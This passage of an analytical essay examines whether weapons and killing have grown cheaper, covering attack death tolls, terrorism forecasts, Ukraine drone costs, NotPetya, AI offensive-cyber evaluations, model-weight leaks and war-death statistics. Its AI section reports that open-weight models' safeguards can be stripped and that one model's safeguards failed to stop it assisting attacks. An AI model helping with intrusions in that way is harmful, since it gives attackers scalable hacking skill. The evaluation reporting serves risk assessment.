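| 1982 | Uiryeong, South Korea | 1 | 56–62 | 56–62 |
| 1985 | Air India Flight 182 | A small group | 329 | Unknown |
| 1995 | Oklahoma City | 1, with a helper | 168 | 84–168 |
| 2001 | Shijiazhuang, China | 1, officially | 108 | 108 |
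| 2001 | September 11 | 19 | 2,977 | 157 |
| 2003 | Daegu, South Korea | 1 | 192 | 192 |
| 2008 | Mumbai | 10 | About 173 | 17 |
| 2011 | Oslo and Utøya, Norway | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| 2015 | Germanwings Flight 9525 | 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 2016 | Nice, France | 1 | At least 84 | At least 84 |

The deadliest attacks by individuals got somewhat worse after the 1980s, but all of them killed fewer than 200 people. Some increase would be likely even without better weapons, because the world's population roughly quadrupled between 1927 and the 2020s. There are now more potential attackers, and more people gather in crowded buildings and vehicles. The list is also incomplete, especially for earlier decades and poorer countries. It gives moderate support to Kelly's claim about individuals over the past century and almost none to his claim about the past 2,000 years.

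Groups can kill more people than lone attackers. September 11 killed about nine times as many people as the Air India bombing, the next deadliest attack in the table. Its toll per hijacker was within the range for lone attackers, as Kelly would predict, but its total toll was high enough to count as mass destruction. If each member of a small team can kill a hundred or more people at once, the team can kill thousands without any new kind of weapon.

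The table shows what people have done, which may be much less than they could have done. Gwern argues that most terrorists choose methods that are poor at killing, and infers that killing is not their main aim. If he is right, the ability to kill could have grown greatly without raising the death tolls. It would also mean that many people who could kill on a large scale do not want to, which lowers the risk as long as their motives stay the same.

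### A forecast from 1975

Predictions that small groups would become far deadlier are old enough to check. In *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War* (1975), Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote that terrorists had so far killed few people but would probably kill more over the next ten to twenty years. He pointed out that infantry weapons had changed little for decades, and argued that this was ending because manufacturers were making guided missiles small enough for one person to carry and fire. He expected terrorists to get some of these missiles once armies had bought large numbers. He also expected power to shift from armies toward ever smaller groups, while modern societies became easier to disrupt.

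Jenkins thought that terrorists already had ways to cause widespread casualties but that moral and practical limits had restrained them, since mass murder could provoke a backlash and seldom helped their cause. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he said at a 1975 meeting at Los Alamos that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than a large death toll.

Ten years later, in *The Future Course of International Terrorism*, Jenkins (1985) still expected more large-scale attacks but no longer thought they would involve high technology or tools of mass destruction.

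The revised forecast was better. Jenkins reviewed the record himself in RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017). Terrorists had rarely used portable missiles, and their arsenal had changed very little. Three-quarters of attacks still involved bombs, and the guns were no different from those of fifty years earlier. Chemical and biological attacks had been rare and not very effective. Analysts had worried about missiles but had not foreseen the internet, which profoundly affected how terrorists communicated and recruited.

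The death toll of the worst attacks did rise, however, growing about tenfold every 10 to 15 years between 1970 and 2001. After September 11, many analysts assumed that this growth would continue and that terrorists would need biological or nuclear weapons to sustain it. At that rate, the toll of the worst attack would have grown from 3,000 deaths in 2001 to roughly 140,000 to 950,000 by 2026. No small group has killed even 3,000 people in one attack since 2001. Jenkins concluded that terrorism had spread into many low-level attacks instead of growing more destructive.

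The rise before 2001 is therefore poor evidence for a technological trend, even though it lasted three decades. Terrorists became deadlier using bombs, guns and airliners, all of which existed in 1970. They mainly changed their tactics and became willing to kill more people.

### Has the cost of killing turned downward?

Similar predictions returned after 2001, now about biology and computers instead of portable missiles. In *Innovation's Darker Future*, Wittes (2010) wrote that violent groups were getting smaller while technology made them dramatically more lethal. He asked readers to imagine billions of people carrying nuclear weapons in their pockets, and called the image only slightly exaggerated. He predicted that governments would probably have to confront individuals' power to cause epidemics by 2025, "if not far sooner".

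That date has passed, and no individual is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic. This doesn't refute Wittes, but his forecast is hard to test because he predicted an ability, which people may have without using. He was puzzled that no catastrophic biological attack had already happened. Possible explanations are the difficulty of the laboratory work and a shortage of people who want to cause an epidemic.

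*The Future of Violence* (Wittes and Blum, 2015) extended the argument to drones, robots and computer networks. Wittes and Blum consider it certain that some of the people technology empowers will use their new abilities to do evil. This is almost bound to be true in a large enough population, for the same reason that Bostrom expects an apocalyptic residual. It does not settle how much harm those people can do, and Kelly disagrees on that point. An essay published by the Hoover Institution makes much the same case as Wittes but adds that the same technologies empower the far larger number of people who want to prevent attacks.

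Myhrvold agrees with Kelly about most of history. He writes that each deadlier weapon, from bronze swords to steel ones and then to tanks, needed a larger investment and a bigger industrial base. Iron may be an early exception, since its ore is far more common than the copper and tin needed for bronze. The Manhattan Project needed about as much labor and capital as the entire American automobile industry before the war. But Myhrvold claims that the pattern has recently reversed, with the cost of lethality falling by "many orders of magnitude in just a generation".

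His evidence for this is that more countries have nuclear weapons, that the Soviet collapse left weapons in poorly governed places, that Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, and above all that molecular biology has become much cheaper. He does not give a series of costs over time. The spread of nuclear weapons to more states does not by itself make them affordable to small groups, and Aum's attacks were extremely expensive for the number of people they killed. The claimed reversal therefore depends mostly on biology, where laboratory tools have clearly become cheaper but nobody has shown that a working weapon has.

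The political scientist John Mueller thinks that such warnings greatly overstate the danger. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he lists about twenty obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome to build and use an atomic bomb. With a 50 percent chance of overcoming each, the chance of overcoming all twenty is:

0.5^20 ≈ 1 in a million

The calculation shows how quickly the chance of success falls as a plan gets longer, but the result depends heavily on the chance assumed for each step. A group with a 90 percent chance at each step would succeed 12 percent of the time. The steps are also not independent, because a group with the skill and money to pass several is more likely to pass the rest. A group that received a finished bomb from a sympathetic official could skip most of the steps. Mueller's method is most convincing for an ordinary group that starts from nothing, and least useful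 for judging the rare group that is unusually capable or well connected.

Kelly raises a related objection to the scenario of a lone scientist with an engineered germ. Such a person would have to test the weapon repeatedly without help and without killing himself or his family. Kelly concludes that the work would need many smart people and a lot of money, and that both bring resistance. This is a reasonable account of how a weapon would be developed, but once released, a contagious disease would spread without further help from its makers, so the number of deaths per killer would have no obvious upper limit. The attacks in the table involved guns, explosives, fires and vehicles, none of which can spread from one victim to the next.

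## Weapons that are cheap to copy: drones, malicious software and AI

An army that fires a missile must pay for the metal, explosive, guidance system and labor all over again before it can fire another. A hacker who has written a malicious program can send it to a million computers for almost nothing. If development costs *F* and each further copy costs *c*, the average cost of *n* copies is:

*F* ÷ *n* + *c*

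Suppose that a drone and a malicious program each cost $10 million to develop, and that each drone costs $500 to build while copying the program is free. A million drones would cost $510 million in total, or $510 each. A million copies of the program would still cost $10 million in total, or $10 each.

Cheap copying lowers the unit cost of destruction, but whoever makes the first copy still pays the $10 million. The cost of getting a first weapon falls only if other people can get the design without paying for its development, because the owner sells it, publishes it or fails to guard it. They may also need things that nobody can copy for free, such as explosives and trained people.

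### Drones

A drone's design and software are easy to copy, but every drone needs a motor, a battery or fuel, and a warhead. Even so, the number of countries with armed drones rose from three in 2010 to more than 40 by 2024, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

Russia's long-range attacks on Ukraine allow a comparison of drones with guided missiles. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses Ukrainian air force reports from September 2022 to December 2024 to estimate what Russia paid for each target it hit. The table compares the Shahed, a drone that explodes on impact, with the Kh-22, apparently Russia's most cost-effective missile. The last row shows the cost per target divided by the payload.

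| | Shahed-type drone | Kh-22 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Share reaching the target | About 10% | 94.6% |
| Payload | 110 pounds | 2,200 pounds |
| Cost per target struck | $350,000 | About $1 million |
| Cost per pound delivered | About $3,200 | About $450 |

The drone costs about a third as much per target but about seven times as much per pound of payload, so it saves money only against targets that a small warhead can damage. The comparison assumes that a Shahed costs $35,000, while published estimates run from $20,000 to $80,000. At $80,000 per drone, hitting each target would cost $800,000, not much less than with the missile. But the data include unarmed decoys as failed drones, so armed Shaheds may succeed more often than the table shows.

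Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, roughly five times as many as the year before, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026). At $35,000 each, they would have cost $1.9 billion. A state at war can afford that, but almost no terrorist group can.

Near the front, both armies use much smaller FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine adopted them in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells. More than 160 Ukrainian companies now make them and can produce over 8 million a year, according to *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026).

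Drones of all kinds now cause 70 to 80 percent of the deaths and injuries on both sides of the Ukraine war, according to a Latvian intelligence service cited in AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukraine's Defense Ministry claims that Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, as reported in Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The ministry says it has video of every case, but Ukrainian units exchange verified hits for new equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can.

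Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, says that eliminating one Russian soldier cost an average of about $918 over the past year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026). His other figures suggest that this omits much of the cost. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) reports that the branch flew 1.7 million sorties in that period. At $918 for each of the 102,000 Russians killed or wounded, the total would be $94 million, or only $55 per sortie. If every sortie had used up a $400 drone, the cost would have been about $6,700 per casualty. The true figure is probably between the two, since many drones return and many others attack vehicles or buildings.

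The $918 also excludes pay. The branch makes up 2.5 percent of the Ukrainian military, which would be 22,500 people if the whole force numbers 900,000. At an assumed $15,000 a year each, their pay comes to about $3,300 per casualty, several times the cost of the equipment. Russia has copied the Ukrainian approach, but it also needs people to carry it out. Brovdi says in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* that Russia's drone units passed 100,000 personnel in spring 2026.

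If one casualty in three died, equipment at $918 and pay would together cost about $12,700 per death. After adjusting for inflation, British bombing in the Second World War cost about 35 times as much per death, and the killings in Rwanda cost less than a hundredth as much. Drones are therefore a cheaper way of killing than industrial bombing, but not cheaper than every older method.

Drones may save more money when they destroy equipment. Brovdi claims that his units destroyed 174 Russian air defense systems in the first five months of 2026, worth about $5.4 billion in total or $31 million each, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ukraine’s drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*. Even if destroying each system took a hundred drones at $35,000 apiece, the drones would cost about a ninth as much as the system. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia has also largely stopped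 using tanks in assaults because cheap drones can find and hit them up to 20 kilometers from the front.

None of these figures is the minimum cost of mass destruction. A private group could buy or build the same drones, but Ukraine's results come from a large force with trained pilots, steady supplies and an enemy army constantly within range. Software that flew the drones without pilots would remove part of the labor cost.

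### NotPetya and the cost of malicious software

The most damaging cyberattack so far shows how cheap it can be to copy a weapon. In June 2017, hackers hid a program, later named NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The American and British governments identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence. The program spread from computer to computer without further help and made their data unreadable. It spread beyond Ukraine and crippled multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. American officials put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

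Nobody has published the attackers' budget. If 20 people had worked on NotPetya for a year at $100,000 each, it would have cost $2 million and caused $5,000 of damage per dollar spent. If it had cost $50 million, it would still have caused $200 of damage per dollar. The attackers saved money by reusing other people's work. One of NotPetya's methods of spreading exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, which had developed it. Another method came from a free program for extracting passwords.

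Brodie and colleagues estimated in 1946 that a million-dollar atomic bomb could do a billion dollars' worth of property damage. That is $12 billion to $13 billion in 2017 dollars, close to the damage from NotPetya. But an atomic bomb would also have killed tens of thousands of people, while NotPetya is not known to have killed anyone. Its victims mostly lost business and had to rebuild their computer systems.

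NotPetya is the worst case on record. Most malicious programs do far less harm, and many fail completely. The attackers could not control where NotPetya spread, and it hit Russian companies as well.

### Why cyberattacks have killed so few people

Malicious software can kill people only indirectly, such as by making a machine malfunction or interrupting medical care. Dangerous machines are harder to attack in large numbers than office computers, because equipment and layout vary between industrial sites. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, is thought to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its makers had to find several previously unknown flaws in Windows and learn how that plant worked. Copying Stuxnet was free, but a copy would not have wrecked a different kind of plant.

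Physical systems often have safeguards, too. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controls of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The breach could have allowed a deadly accident, but the controls shut the plant down. Operators can also switch to manual control, and hospitals can send patients elsewhere. Criminals who lock up a hospital's files usually want a ransom, and a government that killed many people with a cyberattack would risk a war.

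The low death toll may partly reflect undercounting, because a patient who dies after delayed treatment is rarely recorded as a victim of hacking. The health researchers McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients between 2016 and 2021. They counted only patients in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, so the full toll was probably higher. But it would have to be many times their estimate to reach the thousands of deaths that count as mass destruction.

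### How fast AI is getting better at hacking

A serious cyberattack has usually required rare skill as well as software. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, argues that defenders have relied on this shortage of skilled attackers and that AI is now reducing it. If an AI model has the skill, an attacker can run many copies of it at once instead of recruiting more experts.

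Researchers measure this ability with time horizons. They give models a set of hacking tasks, estimate how long each would take a human expert, and calculate the task length at which a model has a given chance of success. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports its results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). *Import AI 452*, by the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, describes a similar study by the nonprofit Lyptus Research, with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The last column converts each doubling time to a yearly rate.

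| Estimate | Chance of success | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, as of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Newer models have exceeded these trends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of UK AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits properly. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans had tried them. Recent growth is clearly fast, but its exact rate is uncertain.

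AI models also perform better when users spend more on each attempt. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Until late 2025, extra spending rarely changed results much. UK AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

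The costs are still low. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The table pairs models that performed about equally well on short hacking tasks. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models solved every time. A range run is one attempt at a long attack on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens.

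| Model | Type | Cost per task | Cost per range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $15.17 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $6.12 | $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $12.50 | About $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $0.28 | $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheap to run but got less far than Opus 4.5 in a simulated network called "The Last Ones". An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulation's 32 steps, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. A model that cost $85 per run and succeeded one time in ten would cost $850 per success.

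Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. An earlier version of the model, which UK AISI tested in April, failed to complete "Cooling Tower".

Amateurs benefit from AI as well. In 2025, even fairly technical users could not complete some difficult hacking exercises with the help of AI chatbots. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available models have since made such exercises feasible for anybody who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

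All of these tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. In UK AISI's simulations, the attacker starts with access to a network that contains known weaknesses. Nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. UK AISI says that its results do not show how models would perform against real, defended systems. RAND points out that tests of attack alone also leave out how much AI helps defenders.

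Controlling a network does not necessarily cause damage, and an attacker who wanted to kill people would still have to find equipment that could do it and get around its safeguards. The tests are therefore good evidence that skilled intrusion is becoming cheaper, but weak evidence about the cost per dollar of damage and almost no evidence about the cost per death.

### Why AI gets cheaper and more expensive at once

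The best AI models cost more to train every year, while any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Both happen because better algorithms and chips let developers do more with the same money. A small company can therefore match an old model cheaply, and a large one can build a model better than any before it.

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The table is based on a hypothetical $500 million model and the assumption that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year.

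| Years from now | Training the best model | Matching today's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $1.2 billion | $167 million |
| 3 | $6.9 billion | $19 million |
| 5 | $40 billion | $2 million |

Most people will never train a model, so the price of using one matters more to them. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. MIT FutureTech's *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of only 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The results probably differ partly because Epoch used the price per token, while MIT FutureTech used the cost of running the whole test, which includes the many extra tokens that newer models often write before they answer.

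After two years, a task that cost $100 would cost 4 cents at Epoch's median rate, but between $1 and $4 at MIT FutureTech's rates. The price drops in UK AISI's data vary just as widely. For the same tasks, a model released four months before GLM-5.2 cost 2.5 times as much, while a model released five months before DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 45 times as much. These are advertised prices, which may reflect competition as much as efficiency.

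### Do dangerous abilities spread by default?

If a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power company, falling costs will eventually give far more people that ability unless governments intervene. More companies will be able to afford to train such a model, and any of them could leak it. Thieves need to break into only the least secure company. The model is a file, so once they have stolen it they can copy it endlessly, and nobody can get it back.

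Encryption has already followed this pattern. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000, or about $1 million in today's money, for each of its codebreaking machines, and governments dominated the field for decades. Once personal computers could run strong encryption, controls on it collapsed. In 2023 Meta meant to restrict its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

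Some developers publish their models' weights, so often nobody has to steal them. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research put the gap at 5.7 months. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

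But a developer can keep its most capable model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The companies with the most computing power usually develop new abilities first, which gives governments and defenders some time before others catch up. Leading companies have also become more secretive about their methods, so competitors have to rediscover them. The gap may not keep narrowing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the newest leading models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

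A shortage of chips could also slow the fall in costs. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year but the price of computing doubled, the cost of training a given model would fall by only a third. Higher prices would do much less to stop somebody from using a model that is already public. At double the price, a DeepSeek V4-Pro run on UK AISI's simulated network would cost $2.38 instead of $1.19.

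## Whether deaths have risen with destructive power

The power and price of a weapon limit how many people an attacker could kill. The number who die also depends on how often governments and groups fight, which weapons they choose and when they stop. The United States made more than 70,000 nuclear weapons and used two in war. Deaths have not grown in proportion to the power of weapons. If they had, the decades since 1945 would have been by far the deadliest in history. Researchers still disagree about whether war has become less deadly, and about how much of any decline is due to luck.

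### War deaths since 1400

The longest worldwide series on conflict deaths comes from political scientist Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog. He tried to count both soldiers and civilians, including those who died of disease and starvation, according to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023). The table shows approximate death rates from this series, taken from Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked*, and a figure for 2025 from a different count that excludes deaths from disease and starvation.

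| Period | Yearly deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 1400 | 2 |
| Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) | 150 |
| First World War | 90 |
| Second World War | 200 |
| 2000 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 |

On these figures, the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes, muskets and slow-firing cannon, killed a larger share of humanity than the First World War, fought with machine guns and high explosives. But the early estimates are uncertain, and Brecke's records are least complete for the distant past and for places outside Europe.

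Grilo (2024), in *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the yearly death rate from conflict between 1400 and 2000. The fitted rate falls by 0.121 orders of magnitude, or about 24 percent, per century. But the year explains only 8.45 percent of the variation, because the rate swings widely between war and peace. For epidemic deaths since 1500, the same method gives a much steeper fall, and the year explains 38.5 percent of the variation.

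Grilo is unsure whether even the direction of the trend for war would stay the same under a different adjustment for deaths missing from the early records. Relative to population, deaths along the trend line fall by about 81 percent over six centuries, but the world's population grew roughly sixteenfold, so the yearly number of deaths along the line about tripled. That increase is still tiny compared with the growth in the power of weapons.

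Recent years have been bad by postwar standards. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) also uses the program's data but gives a total of more than 255,000. The total for 2024 was almost 160,000, according to Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg. The highest total this decade was about 317,000 in 2022, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg.

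States took part in 65 conflicts in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year. Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Massacres of that kind have never required advanced weapons, and the deadliest year since 1989 is still 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide.

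### What a heavy tail does to the average

In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined. On war, he focused on the years after the Cold War and on the "long peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the decades after 1945 when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided all-out war. His critics mostly accept that fewer people have died in battle since 1945. They doubt that this reflects a lasting change, because the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare wars are far larger than the rest.

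In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but much more common than one would expect from the typical values. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with heights. If Americans' heights kept their current average but were distributed like the sizes of wars, 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order could measure many tiny people in a row and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

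Clauset's fit to large wars implies that wars become about 30 percent as common with each tenfold increase in death toll. The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary wars that each killed at least 10,000 people. The last column uses a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution with the same share of wars above 100,000 deaths.

| Deaths of at least | Wars, heavy tail | Wars, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
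| 100,000 | 295 | 295 |
| 1 million | 87 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 26 | Practically 0 |

Under the heavy-tailed distribution, there is a 59 percent chance that none of twenty such wars kills 10 million people. The next twenty might include one that kills more people than all the others combined. The average death toll in either set would be a poor guide to the risk.

A few wars may be far deadlier than the rest because battle deaths can multiply from one year to the next. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths in each year of a conflict with those in the next, for conflicts from 1946 to 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and deaths rise tenfold in each of the next two, it will kill 100,000 in its third year. Very large civil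 wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million.

### Has war declined since 1945?

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million began 93 years apart on average, with a typical deviation of 114 years. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, a 60-year period has about a 52 percent chance of containing none. Scaling past death tolls up to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years, but a 60-year period would still have about an 18 percent chance of containing none. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data neither support nor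 rule out a change.

They also argue that past averages understate the danger. Among conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, with both figures scaled to today's population. Allowing for very large wars that could happen but haven't yet raises the average to 36.9 million. Errors in the historical record hardly affect this result. For example, estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million, but the distribution of war deaths has a heavy tail whichever estimates they use.

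Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could have arisen by chance. He took a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of the list. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He then kept the starting dates of all 95 wars but drew their sizes at random from the historical list, so that wars after 1945 were no more likely to be small than earlier ones. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one.

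By this test, the long peace would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years. This estimate allows for a large war every 12.8 years, the postwar average, so the war in Ukraine does not end the pattern by itself. If the risk of war has not changed, the chance of another war as large as the Second World War is about 43 percent per century.

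The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Modern War Institute, he found no long-term decline in war by any measure and concluded that wars could escalate much further than most people realize. He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the process that produced the two world wars was still in place.

The strongest reply to Clauset, *After the Hemoclysm* by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, criticizes the list of wars he used. The paper points out that the list leaves out early wars unless Britain or France recognized both sides as states, so it omits many colonial wars and makes the 19th century look too peaceful. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel instead used Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Until 1950, about 1.34 wars began per year. At that rate, 82 would have begun in the next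 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few at an unchanged rate is less than one in 10,000.

If wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed in action had continued at their pre-1950 rate, about 40 would have begun after 1950. Only 28 did, and the probability of a count that low at the old rate is about 3 percent. For the largest wars, the evidence is ambiguous, and some versions of the analysis lean against a decline. Earlier studies of much the same history had already identified 1950 as a likely turning point, so these probabilities may make the case for a decline look somewhat stronger than it is.

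Much of the disagreement therefore arises because researchers are discussing different kinds of war. Conventional wars have probably become less frequent, but nobody can yet tell whether the risk of an enormous one has fallen. Clauset's test also has little power to detect a moderate change, as he acknowledges, so it could miss a moderate increase in the risk of huge wars as easily as a moderate decrease.

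The two sides also disagree about whether to divide deaths by population. Spagat and colleagues find much stronger evidence of decline when they do. Clauset objects that this assumes everyone on Earth contributes equally to every war, so that doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier. The case for a decline is weaker for the absolute number of deaths, which is the better measure of how much destruction weapons have done, though the rate per person better measures how safe people are.

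Battle deaths are also an incomplete measure of violence. Military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died, so deaths can fall even if armies injure as many people as before. Disease once caused a much larger share of war deaths. The Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China may have killed tens of millions of people, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action.

### Deterrence

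Several inventors hoped deadlier weapons would shrink armies or end war. Richard Gatling said he wanted his rapid-fire gun to let one soldier do the work of a hundred, so that armies could be smaller. Hiram Maxim, who invented the first fully automatic machine gun, reportedly said it would make war impossible. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, wished for a substance or machine so destructive that nations would have to give up fighting. Armies used machine guns and high explosives in the First World War, which began 18 years after Nobel's death.

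Nuclear weapons may have done what those inventors hoped, because they threaten the attacker's own cities and government even if its army is winning. Suppose that conquering a neighbor is worth $100 billion and nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker $20 trillion. A 0.5 percent chance of retaliation would then cancel the expected gain. Machine guns posed no such threat to the leaders who ordered an attack, and soldiers could reduce their losses by spreading out.

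The historian van Creveld (2000) argues in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that major war grew from about the year 1000 until 1945, when nuclear weapons interrupted the trend. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war, though India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, were among the eight pairs of states in conflict in 2025. But Gat (2019) notes in *Is War Declining* that the three longest periods of peace between the great powers all came after 1815, and two of them ended before nuclear weapons existed. Nuclear deterrence cannot explain those two, so something else may also have contributed to the third.

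The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 makes it hard to tell whether the superpowers later held back because of nuclear deterrence or because of what they had learned from the war. Spagat and colleagues describe how the conflict came dangerously close to nuclear war, and how each side tried and failed to conquer the other's half of the country. American planners had given little serious thought to limited war before the conflict. Afterward, the superpowers competed fiercely but mostly left each other's core territory alone.

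Deterrence could also make war rarer while raising the expected number of deaths. The figures below are invented and describe war between great powers.

| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of war | 2% | 0.2% |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 million | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths per year | 400,000 | 2 million |
| Chance of 80 years without war | 20% | 85% |

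A world with nuclear weapons is five times as dangerous on average as one without them, but someone looking back over 80 years would probably see only peace. So the low death toll since 1945 does not show that rising destructive power has been harmless. Deterrence also does little to restrain attackers nobody can identify.

### Norms, trade and luck

John Mueller argues that people have gradually come to see war as stupid and discreditable. Spagat (2023), in *The Decline of Conventional War*, quotes Mueller's 1990 claim that war was apparently becoming obsolete, "at least in the developed world". A change in attitudes could explain why many countries able to build nuclear weapons have never threatened their neighbors. But a gradual change fits less well with a sharp break around 1950, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that one country's leaders can ignore a norm that most others accept.

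People have also mistaken a lull in war for progress before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes a writer, evidently from around the time of the Crimean War, who thought wars had clearly been getting rarer even though fighting had just ended nearly forty years of peace.

Trade might discourage war because each side would lose customers and suppliers, but the statistical evidence is mixed. Clauset cites research in which economic ties and alliances reduce the risk of war. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeats an earlier study of military disputes, but counts only wars between states, and finds no effect. Such wars are so rare that a study could easily miss a real benefit. Peacekeeping, the end of most colonial rule and the end of the Cold War may also have helped prevent wars.

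Luck probably also played a part. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Nobody knows how likely the incident was to lead to war. If the Cold War had contained ten crises, each with a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the world would have had about a 60 percent chance of avoiding one. Avoiding it would have looked like successful deterrence, despite the 40 percent risk of war.

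### What survival can and cannot show

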